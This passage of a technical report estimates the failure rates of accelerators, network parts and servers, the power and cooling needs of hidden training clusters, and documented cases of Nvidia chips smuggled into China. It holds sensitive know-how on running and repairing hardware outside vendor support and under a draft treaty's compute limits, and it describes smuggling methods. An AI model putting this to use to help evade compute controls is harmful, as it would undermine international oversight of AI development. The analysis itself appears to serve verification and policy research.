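Not all of these failures destroyed a GPU. Some were in network links or storage, and the clusters' software returned a server to use once it passed all its health checks. If every failure had destroyed a GPU, RSC-1 would have lost about 30% of its GPUs in a year, and nothing suggests that it did.

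A cluster could have dozens of interruptions and need to retire only one server, because the same bad server can cause many failures. This makes it even harder to infer permanent losses from interruptions. Kokolis and colleagues warn that a large job can restart on the same defective server repeatedly unless that server is found and removed. Meta's rule was that no server should stop a second job, so it tested every server at least every five minutes and immediately removed any with serious problems, including uncorrectable memory errors and failed row substitutions.

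Logs that identify the part at fault give a tighter upper limit. In the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs and HBM caused 220 interruptions, so the permanent loss from these causes was at most 9% a year. In Meta's more recent job on 32,000 GPUs, the equivalent limit is about 4%. Most memory errors on Delta's H100s did not lead to a replacement, so the real figure was probably well below either limit.

### New, used and old accelerators

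Engineers often describe the failure rate of hardware over time as a bathtub curve. The rate starts high as parts with manufacturing or installation defects fail, stays low for a long period of more or less random failures, then rises again as parts wear out. Delta followed the first part of this curve. Its error rate fell by about 90% after the testing period, and Cui and colleagues found no clear upward or downward trend over the next two and a half years.

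The Weibull distribution, one of those that Min and colleagues considered for Titan, can describe any one of these stages. The share of parts that survive to age *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)*ᵏ*)

where *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The failure rate falls with age if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, and rises if *k* is above 1.

The shape *k* makes a big difference to someone who buys used chips. Suppose that 5% of a batch fails in the first three years. About 3% of the survivors will fail in the next two years if the failure rate is constant, but 17% will if *k* is 3. The buyer can't tell which case applies from the 5% alone, and would need to know when the failures occurred.

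A stockpile of used accelerators is mostly past its early failures, because previous owners will have returned the worst parts under warranty. But a holder of smuggled chips still in their original packaging has to absorb the early failures, as well as any damage from shipping. Even used servers may have a second round of early problems after a move, as connections work loose.

Wear-out is a more serious worry for a long pause. H100s delivered in early 2023 would be almost six years old at the end of 2028. They would be older than Titan's GPUs were when most of their failures occurred, but younger than Blue Waters' GPUs, which still had few failures at eight years old.

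Other evidence about old accelerators is weaker. Oak Ridge's next supercomputer, Summit, ran more than 27,000 V100s, the model before the A100, from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. He also cites an anonymous commenter who said that less than 20% of the GPUs in their university cluster had failed in six years, or under 4% a year. Neither is a proper count of failures, but both would be surprising if accelerators normally wore out within three or four years.

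Identical servers make it easier to pool parts, but they may share a batch defect. In early 2015, Titan's 18,688 identical GPUs had worked well for two years. Accelerators from several batches would be less likely to fail at the same time.

### A range for the annual loss

The evidence supports three rough rates for accelerators alone, leaving out the baseboards and other parts around them.

| Case | Permanent failures per year | Left after two years | Main evidence |
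|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 99% | Delta's A100s and Blue Waters, both about 0.4% |
| Middle | 3% | 94% | Upper end of the range for Delta's H100s; about 4% for Titan over its whole life |
| High | 10% | 81% | Titan's failures compressed into two years, about 11%; upper limit from the Llama 3 run, 9% |

The low rate assumes good cooling, moderate use and operators who have already removed defective parts. It is the only one of the three rates taken directly from replacement counts on healthy machines, and it might also apply to a well-run hidden cluster.

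The middle rate allows for constant training, warmer air and chips of uncertain history. No single study establishes it. It is several times the rate on Delta because the conditions would be worse, but it is below the limit of about 4% implied by Meta's recent job. For an ordinary stockpile of H100s, a rate between the low and middle ones seems most likely.

The high rate applies to a stockpile with a serious shared defect or very poor conditions. Losses that average 10% a year could be very uneven. A holder of a thousand accelerators might lose almost none for a year and then hundreds within months.

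## Failures of switches, optical links and other server parts

A working accelerator is no use to a large run if its server or network link has failed. Even a modest cluster has thousands of these parts, so their number matters as well as how often each one fails.

### The network of a 1,024-GPU cluster

A cluster of 128 eight-GPU servers needs 1,024 links into its network, one per GPU. Suppose the switches have 64 ports each. To give every GPU its full speed, each first-layer switch uses 32 ports for GPUs and 32 for links up to the second layer:

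first layer: 1,024 / 32 = 32 switches

second layer: 1,024 / 64 = 16 switches

That makes 48 switches and 2,048 links. Half the links connect servers to switches, and the other half connect the two layers of switches. If every link is optical, the cluster needs 4,096 transceivers.

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* gives almost the same count for a real design with 127 servers, which also has 32 first-layer and 16 second-layer switches. But NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists only 2,044 transceivers for that design, because each module carries two links. The design also has 16 switches for storage traffic and 16 for management. Smaller clusters need much less equipment, and a single 64-port switch can connect 64 GPUs without a second layer.

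### Alibaba's failure rates

Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, has published failure rates for its own networks. Each month, 0.057% of its links between servers and first-layer switches fail, a figure that Borrill (2026), in *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, repeats in a survey of network faults. For first-layer switches the rate is 0.051%. Over 24 months, the example cluster would have

1,024 × 0.00057 × 24 ≈ 14 link failures

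32 × 0.00051 × 24 ≈ 0.4 switch failures

So the cluster would lose about 14 links and have roughly a one-in-three chance of losing at least one first-layer switch. Alibaba's rates don't cover the upper half of the network. If links and switches there fail as often as those in the lower half, the expected totals rise to 28 links and 0.6 switches.

The link failure rate counts dead transceivers, damaged cables and bad ports together. Cleaning the connector would probably fix some failed links. The rate also leaves out links that drop briefly and recover, and links that keep working but slowly.

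Some switch failures don't destroy any hardware. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 180,000 data-center switches in which software bugs caused 17% of failures. During one OpenAI training run on 75,000 GPUs, second-layer switches needed a reboot four times. In the case the paper describes in detail, the switch was forwarding traffic again two minutes later.

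### Other data on optics and cables

Meta reported worse reliability for its transceivers than Alibaba did for its links. According to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), Meta reported 500,000 to 1 million device-hours between failures for its 400-gigabit pluggable transceivers, and 550,000 "globally". At 550,000 hours, about 1.6% of transceivers fail each year. The example cluster would have 130 failures in two years if a "device" is one end of one link, or 65 if it is a module that carries two.

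This evidence has some weaknesses. Meta presented the numbers in a comparison with a newer kind of optics, and its partner in the study, Broadcom, sells that kind. Converge Digest reported that the pluggable modules were tested for about 2 million hours, so the range of 500,000 to 1 million hours between failures would reflect only two to four failures. The global figure presumably rests on more data.

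Two other estimates are further apart. Borrill reproduces an industry slide that assumes 10 million hours before a transceiver fails for good, which would mean only four to seven failures in the example cluster. He hasn't confirmed which organization made the slide. It also gives a failure every seven days for a cluster with a million transceivers, although its own assumption implies one every ten hours. At the other extreme, *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation in which each link between a server and a switch lasts five years on average.

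| Basis of the estimate | What it counts | Expected in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Slide reproduced by Borrill | Transceivers that fail for good | 4 to 7 |
| Alibaba's rate, applied to all links | Failed links | 28 |
| Meta's Llama 3 run, scaled to this cluster | Interruptions from switches and cables | 30 |
| Meta's transceivers, from Patel and colleagues | Failed transceivers | 65 to 130 |
| Five-year lifetime cited by Ferrero and colleagues | Failed server links | 410 |

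The three middle rows come from equipment in use, so 30 to 130 is the most believable range. Even 130 failures is only about 3% of the 4,096 transceiver ends.

Copper cables would fail less often than optical links. Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure* puts the failure rate of optical links at up to 100 times that of copper, though Microsoft is promoting its own alternative to both. But copper can't replace most of the links in a cluster of 128 servers because its reach is too short.

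Dust can also interrupt the signal in a pluggable optical module by passing through the light's path, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). Patel and colleagues note that technicians can spend considerable time cleaning fiber ends. A cluster in an improvised building would probably have more faults from dirt than Alibaba's or Meta's clusters do.

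### Unstable and slow links

A link flaps when it drops and comes back, often within seconds. Nobody seems to have a reliable general figure for how often this happens. The slide that Borrill reproduces assumes one flap per transceiver every 300,000 hours, or one every three days across the example cluster. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) uses a deliberately pessimistic rate of ten flaps per minute in a cluster of about 64,000 GPUs. Scaled down to 1,024 GPUs, that is one flap every six minutes, almost 700 times the slide's rate.

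A link can also lose speed without dropping. Ferrero and colleagues simulated 16 GPUs and cut one GPU's link capacity by 50 to 88%. With a fixed communication plan, the whole exchange slowed to the speed of that link. They cite an earlier finding that slowdowns from congestion last 72 minutes on average, while those from faulty hardware can last much longer. An operator who notices a slow link can usually fix it or stop using it, so the cluster loses time more than parts.

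### Why rare faults stop very large runs

In a conventional network, each GPU has a single link to a single switch. If that link stays down for long enough, the connection fails and the run has to restart. At Alibaba's failure rate, any given link fails about once every 146 years. A cluster with 1,024 links would therefore have a failure every 52 days, and one with 100,000 links would have a failure every 13 hours.

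With the five-year lifetime cited by Ferrero and colleagues, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a link failure in under half an hour. They say this would happen "even if" links lasted that long, which implies that five years is generous, but Alibaba's links last almost 30 times longer. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026) similarly calls a 0.01% failure rate "a daily guarantee" in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. If that rate is per day, a cluster of 10,000 would average one failure a day, but about a third of days would have none.

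Large companies limit the damage with extra connections. Alibaba connects each network card to two first-layer switches, so the card stays connected if one of its links breaks. *HPN* (Qian, Zhai and Cao, 2025) reports that the new design raised training performance by more than 14.9%, but the gain also reflects other changes, such as better distribution of traffic.

OpenAI and Microsoft divide each network card's bandwidth among four or eight separate networks, and each card spreads its packets over more than a hundred paths. When a packet is lost, the card stops using that path within tens of microseconds and resends the packet on another. With eight networks, losing one server link reduces the card's bandwidth by only an eighth.

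Araujo and colleagues leave flapping links between switches in service because they barely affect training. In a 50,000-GPU run, one faulty transceiver on a first-layer switch repeatedly cut links to three servers. The run slowed by about 25% for a minute but didn't stop. The transceiver in the server is still a weak point because it carries all four of the card's links. If it drops out, the connection fails as it would in an ordinary network.

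This method needs newer network cards than most H100 servers have. A thousand-GPU cluster can do without it, because a link failure every 52 days adds little to the interruptions from other causes.

A holder who spreads a cluster over several sites would also depend on long-distance fiber, which is less reliable. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that a typical fiber vendor's links at Facebook failed about every three months and took 13 hours to repair. That comes to seven or eight outages in two years, totaling about four days, which low-communication training could tolerate.

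### Parts inside the server

Less public data is available on host server parts. In the Llama 3 run, network cards caused seven unexpected interruptions, solid-state drives and power supplies three each, and system memory two. At the same rates, 128 servers would have about six interruptions from network cards over two years, and two or three from each of the other parts. These counts exclude failures that didn't stop the run, such as one power supply failing in a server with spares.

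Lablup quotes a breakdown of faults from Minder, a monitoring system at ByteDance. Network cards that the operating system could no longer detect made up 5.7% of faults, and optical cables with built-in transceivers made up 0.9%. A reboot may bring a missing card back, so the card isn't necessarily broken.

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, recorded 1,030 hard drive failures in 30.2 million drive-days in early 2026, or 1.2% a year. GPU servers mostly use solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, so this rate is only a rough guide. With ten drives per server, the example cluster would lose about 32 of its 1,280 drives in two years at that rate. A 2015 study of Facebook's servers, which DSHR's Blog (2022) summarizes, found that failure rates of solid-state drives did not rise steadily with wear.

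*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites less encouraging figures for IBM's AI clusters, where the hardware failure rate was 2 to 5% a month and many failures needed repair by the vendor. If the percentage refers to servers, 128 servers would have between 60 and 150 failures in two years. That total presumably includes faulty GPUs, but it suggests that adding up separate rates for each part may miss many failures.

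Whether a holder can replace a part depends largely on how specific it is to one design.

| Part | Which servers it fits | Effect of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Most servers | Loss of local data |
| Memory module | Servers of the same memory generation | A restart, perhaps with less memory |
| Network card | Many servers, though some use custom boards | One GPU loses its own link |
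| Power supply | Usually one maker's related models | Often none, if the server has spares |
| Fan | Often one server design | Often none, as other fans speed up |
| Main board | One server design | The server stops |
| GPU baseboard | Servers built for that GPU generation | Up to eight GPUs stop |

The parts most likely to need replacing are mostly ordinary products. Matching fans and power supplies are harder to find, but a holder with many identical servers can pool them. The baseboard is the worst part to lose, because software can't easily work around a broken NVLink connection on it. *R2CC* (2025) explains that NVLink doesn't report failed transfers in a way that lets a program resume them. However, these connections don't seem to fail often.

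### Getting the network and keeping it running

Once a cluster has a network, failures of network parts should be manageable. If switch failures average 0.6 over two years, two spare switches would be enough with about 98% probability. Without a spare, the operator could still replace a broken first-layer switch with one from the second layer, because NVIDIA's design uses the same model in both. The cluster would then lose a sixteenth of its bandwidth between first-layer switches. Each failed accelerator taken out of service also frees as many as four transceiver ends.

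Transceivers are also easy to replace. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* says that swapping a pluggable transceiver takes seconds. They come in standard formats, and Patel and colleagues note that customers can generally choose a transceiver vendor independently of the switch vendor.

This advantage disappears with the newer co-packaged optics, which place the optical parts beside the switch chip. In Meta's tests, these ran for 2.6 million hours between failures, almost five times longer than pluggable modules. But a fault that technicians can't repair could disable 64 ports of 800 gigabits at once. Converge Digest reports that Meta has since logged more than 50 million device-hours and that the optics' long-term failure rates are still unsettled. Someone without resupply would probably be better off with pluggable modules, even though they fail more often.

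So the main difficulty is getting the equipment in the first place. Anyone who can afford the accelerators can probably afford the networking, which Patel and colleagues estimate at about 15% of the cost of a large cluster of Nvidia's GB300 racks. Scarcity isn't much of an obstacle either. Microsoft estimates that tens of millions of optical cables ship worldwide each year, though many are presumably too slow for training.

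Several companies make suitable switches, and a reference design from AMD lists Arista, Ciena, Nokia, Cisco, Dell and Juniper. Fewer make the fastest switch chips, and those in the clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe came from Broadcom and Nvidia, both American. But the example cluster doesn't need the fastest chips, because 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second add up to 25.6 terabits per second, half the capacity of the 51.2-terabit chips in some of those clusters.

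A large industrial state could supply much of this equipment itself. China has several of the world's largest transceiver makers, including InnoLight and Eoptolink, and Huawei makes data-center switches. Alibaba builds its AI networks from unbranded switches that run SONiC, an open-source operating system, according to the SONiC Foundation's *SONiC Alibaba Data Center Network Use Case* (2024). Chinese manufacturers still rely on American chips for some of the fastest products. A complete cutoff of those chips could mean slower equipment and more switches, but it would be unlikely to leave a state-backed cluster without a network.

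A private group, or a state without such industry, would have to buy its switches and optics abroad, and a pause that covered only accelerators would still allow this. If controls extended to fast switches, a group that already had its network would be little affected over two years, but one that had only accelerators might have to use the 100-gigabit connections common in older data centers. In the earlier example of a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, those connections cut training to about a sixth of full speed.

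## Power and cooling requirements

A cluster also needs a building that can supply its electricity and remove its heat. Manufacturers publish a maximum power rating for each server and rack. NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-GPU H100 server, and NVIDIA lists about 14.3 kilowatts for a B200 server. NVIDIA's user guide for the newer B300 server (2025) gives 14.5 kilowatts in one table and 15 in another. A GB200 rack with 72 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's guide to the rack (2025), and Lenovo rates the GB300 version at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155.

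| Equipment | Accelerators | Rated power | Per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 10.2 kW | 1.3 kW |
| B200 server | 8 | 14.3 kW | 1.8 kW |
| B300 server | 8 | 14.5 to 15 kW | 1.8 to 1.9 kW |
| GB200 rack | 72 | About 120 kW | 1.7 kW |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 135 kW | 1.9 kW |

Newer accelerators each draw more power but use less for the same amount of computing. If a B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, its server draws about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a little over half the figure for an H100 server.

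### Measured power

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) recorded a median draw of 7.9 kilowatts from one H100 server while it trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. The server never drew more than 8.5 kilowatts, even in a stress test that loaded all the processors at once, and it drew 1.9 kilowatts when idle. These measurements don't support the assumption in NVIDIA's planning guide that H100 servers run at or near their rated maximum all the time.

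One server training alone might not be typical of a cluster, so *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) also uses public data from runs on several servers. It found that even demanding workloads averaged no more than 76% of rated power.

Less public data is available on Blackwell chips. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) measured one GPU per server rather than the whole machine. Training a large vision transformer drew 93% of the B200's 1,000-watt rating and 92% of the B300's 1,100-watt rating, while an older type of image model drew 58% and 46%. Language models, like the vision transformer, consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to their power use.

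### A cluster of 10,000 H100s

For 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, the rated power is

1,250 × 10.2 kW ≈ 13 MW

Cooling and electrical losses come on top. Engineers express them as power usage effectiveness, the electricity used by the whole site divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. An overhead of 30% means a ratio of 1.3:

13 MW × 1.3 ≈ 17 MW

At the measured 7.9 kilowatts per server, the totals fall to about 10 and 13 megawatts. Switches add little to this; in NVIDIA's design for 127 servers, the training network's 48 switches use about 5% as much power as the servers.

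Meta's estimate is similar. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) calculate that 108,000 H100s would fit within 150 megawatts, or 13.9 megawatts per 10,000, including the network, storage and supporting servers. That budget seems to exclude cooling, for which Meta plans about a ninth more, bringing the total to about 15 megawatts per 10,000.

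A cluster of 1,000 H100s, at 1.3 to 1.7 megawatts, is a small industrial load, and a cluster of 10,000 is a medium-sized one. By comparison, a large electric arc furnace at a steel mill can draw around 100 megawatts, and a big aluminum smelter several hundred. The Project Rainier data center in Indiana draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

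Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware. A thousand H100s drawing 1.3 megawatts would use about 23 gigawatt-hours in two years. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $2.3 million, less than a tenth of the price of the accelerators at $25,000 each.

### Why dense racks need liquid

Air can remove only a limited amount of heat from a rack. NVIDIA's planning guide specifies about 4.4 cubic meters of air per minute for each kilowatt, and at that flow the air warms by about 11°C. A rack of four H100 servers, at 40.8 kilowatts, therefore needs 3 cubic meters per second. A 120-kilowatt rack would need almost 9, with air moving at about 27 kilometers per hour through the whole front of the rack. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature.

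The parts are also packed more tightly. An H100 server is 36 centimeters tall, which leaves room for big heat sinks and fans. Each tray in a GB200 rack is less than 5 centimeters tall and holds four GPUs and two CPUs. Help Net Security reports that any rack above 100 kilowatts requires liquid cooling. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, though the limit also depends on the chips.

In a liquid-cooled rack, pipes called manifolds carry coolant to metal cold plates on the processors. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant and passes its heat to the building's water loop, and sensors detect leaks. ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*, a reseller's page, describes a unit inside the rack that can remove up to 250 kilowatts of heat and has a spare pump. The rack still needs some cold air. Lenovo says that liquid removes 118 kilowatts of heat from its GB300 rack and air removes 18.

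Tom's Hardware's *Cooling system for a single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra NVL72 rack* puts the cost of the cooling parts at about $50,000 per rack, a small fraction of the rack's price, which is in the millions. Someone with a complete rack already has the cold plates and manifolds, but may lack the water loop and the equipment that releases its heat outdoors.

A building without a water loop can still house these chips. Meta put 83,000 GB200 GPUs in data centers designed for air cooling. It split each group of 72 between two racks, at about 50 kilowatts each, and placed two cooling racks beside each one to cool the liquid coolant with room air. The cooling racks used about 3% as much power as the servers, but each group took up six racks of floor space instead of one. Meta designed its racks for this arrangement, so the owner of a standard 72-GPU rack could not simply copy it.

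H100 servers are much easier to power and cool, because they are air-cooled and their owner can spread them across more racks. NVIDIA's guide allows one, two or four servers per rack, and using one reduces the load to 10.2 kilowatts per rack. The main drawback is the extra floor space, and the spread is limited because the InfiniBand cables that link the servers in this design can't be longer than 50 meters.

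### Rapid load swings

Synchronized training puts an unusual load on the power supply because all the GPUs' power draw rises and falls together. Every GPU works near its maximum during the forward and backward passes, then draws less power while it waits for any part of the all-reduce that doesn't overlap with computation. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows these swings on racks of H100s, mostly at rates between once every five seconds and three times a second. The earlier example of 1,024 H100s, at about two seconds per step, falls within that range.

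*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the swing:

Δ*P* = *N* (*P*ₘₐₓ − *P*ᵢ) / *η*

When GPUs go from idle to full load, the power they draw from the supply rises by the number of GPUs times the difference between each one's rated and idle power, divided by the efficiency of the power supplies. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) reports an idle power of 72.5 watts for an H100, whose maximum is 700 watts. If the power supplies are 95% efficient, the draw of 10,000 H100s could swing by 6.6 megawatts.

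That is an upper limit, because GPUs use more than idle power while they communicate and don't all change at the same instant. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) covers several jobs with an average load of about 15 megawatts. Their power use swung by 4.7 megawatts when their steps lined up, and by 3.2 megawatts when a scheduler coordinated their starting times. A cluster that runs a single job can't do this, but low-communication training might help because separate groups don't have to pause together at every step.

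Repeated swings can set off oscillations in the grid if they match one of its natural frequencies. Long transmission lines respond below one cycle per second, and neighboring generators respond between about 1 and 2.5 cycles per second. The shafts of large turbines respond from about seven cycles per second upward, and prolonged vibration can damage them. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019 in which a faulty power plant in Florida drove oscillations of about 200 megawatts. The incident caused no serious disruption, although the oscillations were 30 times the largest swing that 10,000 H100s could produce.

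A hidden cluster on a large grid is therefore unlikely to cause this kind of trouble. A cluster on a small grid or its own generators is more likely to, because its load could rise and fall by a third or more every second or two. According to NVIDIA, power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand.

### Smoothing the load

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies for power swings. The first is software that gives the GPUs pointless arithmetic whenever their activity drops. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it occupied CPUs to monitor the GPUs every millisecond, and a crash in Firefly could also crash the training run. Meta has since used a simpler program that runs all the time and reduces its activity when it interferes with training. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the power swings from training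 across a whole region of data centers and slowed training by less than 3%.

The second remedy is a feature of the GB200, absent from the H100, that lets operators set a minimum power level and limit how fast power rises or falls. In a simulation based on a real training run, setting the minimum at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. The GPUs can also briefly exceed their rating by 10%, so even with that minimum, power can still vary by about 20% of the rating.

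The power-smoothing hardware in some newer Nvidia racks also wears out. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its life at one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues are more optimistic and call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. If Oracle is right, the hardware might not last through a two-year pause, but an operator could switch to software smoothing, with an overhead of a few percent.

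The third remedy is energy storage in each rack, which charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute. It wastes little energy and can lower the peak load, but it takes up space and costs more. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with smoothing on the GPUs. Nvidia's GB300 rack does this, according to the company's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*.

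### Performance under a power limit

An operator who can't get enough electricity can set a lower power limit on each GPU. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter language model on servers with four H100s or four H200s (an H100 with more and faster memory). The GB200 figures below come from Meta's simulations of larger training runs.

| Accelerator | Power limit | Share of full power | Share of full speed |
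|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 400 W | 57% | 82% |
| H100 | 200 W | 29% | 32% |
| H200 | 400 W | 57% | 65% |
| H200 | 200 W | 29% | 26% |
| GB200 | 1,000 W | 83% | 95% |
| GB200 | 900 W | 75% | 88% |

A chip's last few hundred watts add little speed because power rises faster than clock rate. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of pure matrix arithmetic, both chips sped up greatly between 200 and 400 watts but gained only about 10% for each extra 100 watts above 500.

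Limiting every GPU to 400 watts preserves more of the cluster's speed than switching off enough servers to save the same power, but a 200-watt limit preserves less. Lowering the limit from 700 to 400 watts saves at most 2.4 kilowatts per H100 server. A server that normally draws 7.9 kilowatts then needs at least 5.5, or 70%, and keeps 82% of its speed. Switching off 30% of the servers would leave the cluster with 70% of its speed. At 200 watts, each server would still use at least 49% of its normal power but would run at 32% of full speed, while switching off half the servers would leave the cluster with 50%.

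Very low power limits also make performance less predictable. Ujeniya and colleagues found that performance per watt varied noticeably at 300 watts and below, partly from one GPU to another. In synchronized training, the slowest GPU limits the speed of the whole cluster. Some chips also slow down abruptly as the limit drops. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a 600-watt Blackwell card running an already trained language model lost no speed when limited to 400 watts but became three times slower at 300. That test involved no training, but it suggests that operators can't safely extrapolate from moderate limits to severe ones.

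### Heat, power quality and failures

Heat normally slows an accelerator before it damages it. According to a copy of Nvidia's H100 card specifications on Manuals.plus, software begins to slow the card at its temperature limit, and the hardware halves the clock speed two degrees above that. Nvidia's planning guide limits intake air for H100 servers to 30°C near sea level, 25°C above about 300 meters and 20°C above 1,500 meters. It also requires fine filters wherever the incoming air may be dirty.

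The long-term effect is harder to estimate. Titan's GPUs lasted longer where the air was cooler, but nobody seems to have published failure rates for H100s at different temperatures. The allowance for warm air in the middle estimate of 3% a year is therefore a guess.

There seems to be even less evidence on voltage dips and surges. The effect of complete outages is easier to calculate. If the power failed once a week and restarting took six hours, the cluster would lose about 4% of its time, on top of interruptions from other causes. Frequent cuts could also damage parts, but there are no published figures on how often this happens.

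### When power and cooling are decisive

A shortage of electricity usually reduces output without stopping the hardware. A cluster with enough power for only half of its servers can run that half, or somewhat more with a moderate power limit on the GPUs. But the total draw must stay within what the wiring can carry. Ardestani and colleagues give the example of an electrical panel that tolerates a 10% overload for 17 minutes but cuts the power within a minute at a 40% overload. Meta's control software therefore lowers the limits on all the GPUs behind a panel when the panel nears its capacity.

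The newest equipment is more often unusable without the right cooling. Without liquid cooling, a 72-GPU rack can't do useful work at any power limit, because its processors have cold plates instead of large heat sinks. An H100 server can still run in a warm room, though more slowly, or its owner can switch off nearby servers to reduce the heat.

Power and cooling requirements do little to keep a cluster below the draft treaty's threshold. In theory, 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. They fit in two servers, which need about 20 kilowatts, including 30% overhead. With 100 kilowatts, a cluster could run about 80 H100s, enough for five times as many operations in the same period before any losses. Power is a greater constraint on clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators, which need a site with an industrial power connection.

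## Smuggled hardware in use: documented cases, repair and missing vendor support

Accelerators that Nvidia refuses to support are already running in China, so there is some direct evidence of how people use and repair them. Most of it comes from prosecutors, journalists and company filings, which describe where the hardware went in much more detail than how well it works.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

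Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody has counted the chips. Epoch AI combined estimates from two methods.

One method starts with diversions outside China. Allegations from court cases and news investigations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that about 80% of the reported volume is accurate, and that only about 25% of all diversion has come to light. Those two assumptions alone would give

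282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Epoch AI also discounted individual cases, assuming, for example, that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China. Its median for this method is about 530,000.

The other method starts with sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through them. Typical values from those ranges give

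75 × 1,600 / 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips

After adding 2025, when about half of the smuggled chips were faster Blackwell models, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a rate of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80%. Two cases, those of Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged total. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The Megaspeed figure comes from the other 50,000, which may or may not be in China.

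Averaging the two methods produced a narrower range than either gives alone, which is reasonable only if their errors are independent. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took much of its seller method from the Center, and ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure for 2024.

More recently, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reported that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped ship at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* puts this at about 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, with more than twice the computing capacity that Epoch AI lists for Megaspeed. But EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* says the network supplied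 either chips or access to their computing power, and that nobody has established how much hardware physically reached China. Epoch AI deliberately left out computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, so its figure and the newer one can't simply be added.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion. The department did not say in its rule that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

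### Complete servers

The largest cases involve complete machines. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks in spring 2025. At the average price implied by Epoch AI's table, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 accelerators, or 2,000 eight-GPU servers. The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses to deceive auditors. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one defendant, a Supermicro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty.

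The New York Times has since traced nearly 400 servers to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. Most contained H100s or H200s, according to its article in The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). If each server has eight accelerators, they hold about 3,200, more than the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

Smaller cases have had more mixed results. Gerut describes a Florida case in which 400 A100s reached China, but police stopped two other shipments, one of ten complete supercomputers and one of 50 separate H200s. In another case, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but a company's compliance checks blocked the purchase.

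Six people told The Information that smugglers had sent Blackwell servers for DeepSeek to data centers in permitted countries, taken them apart there, and imported the parts into China. DeepSeek would have had to reassemble and test the servers without Nvidia's help, but if the shipments included every part, it would still have had the matching baseboards.

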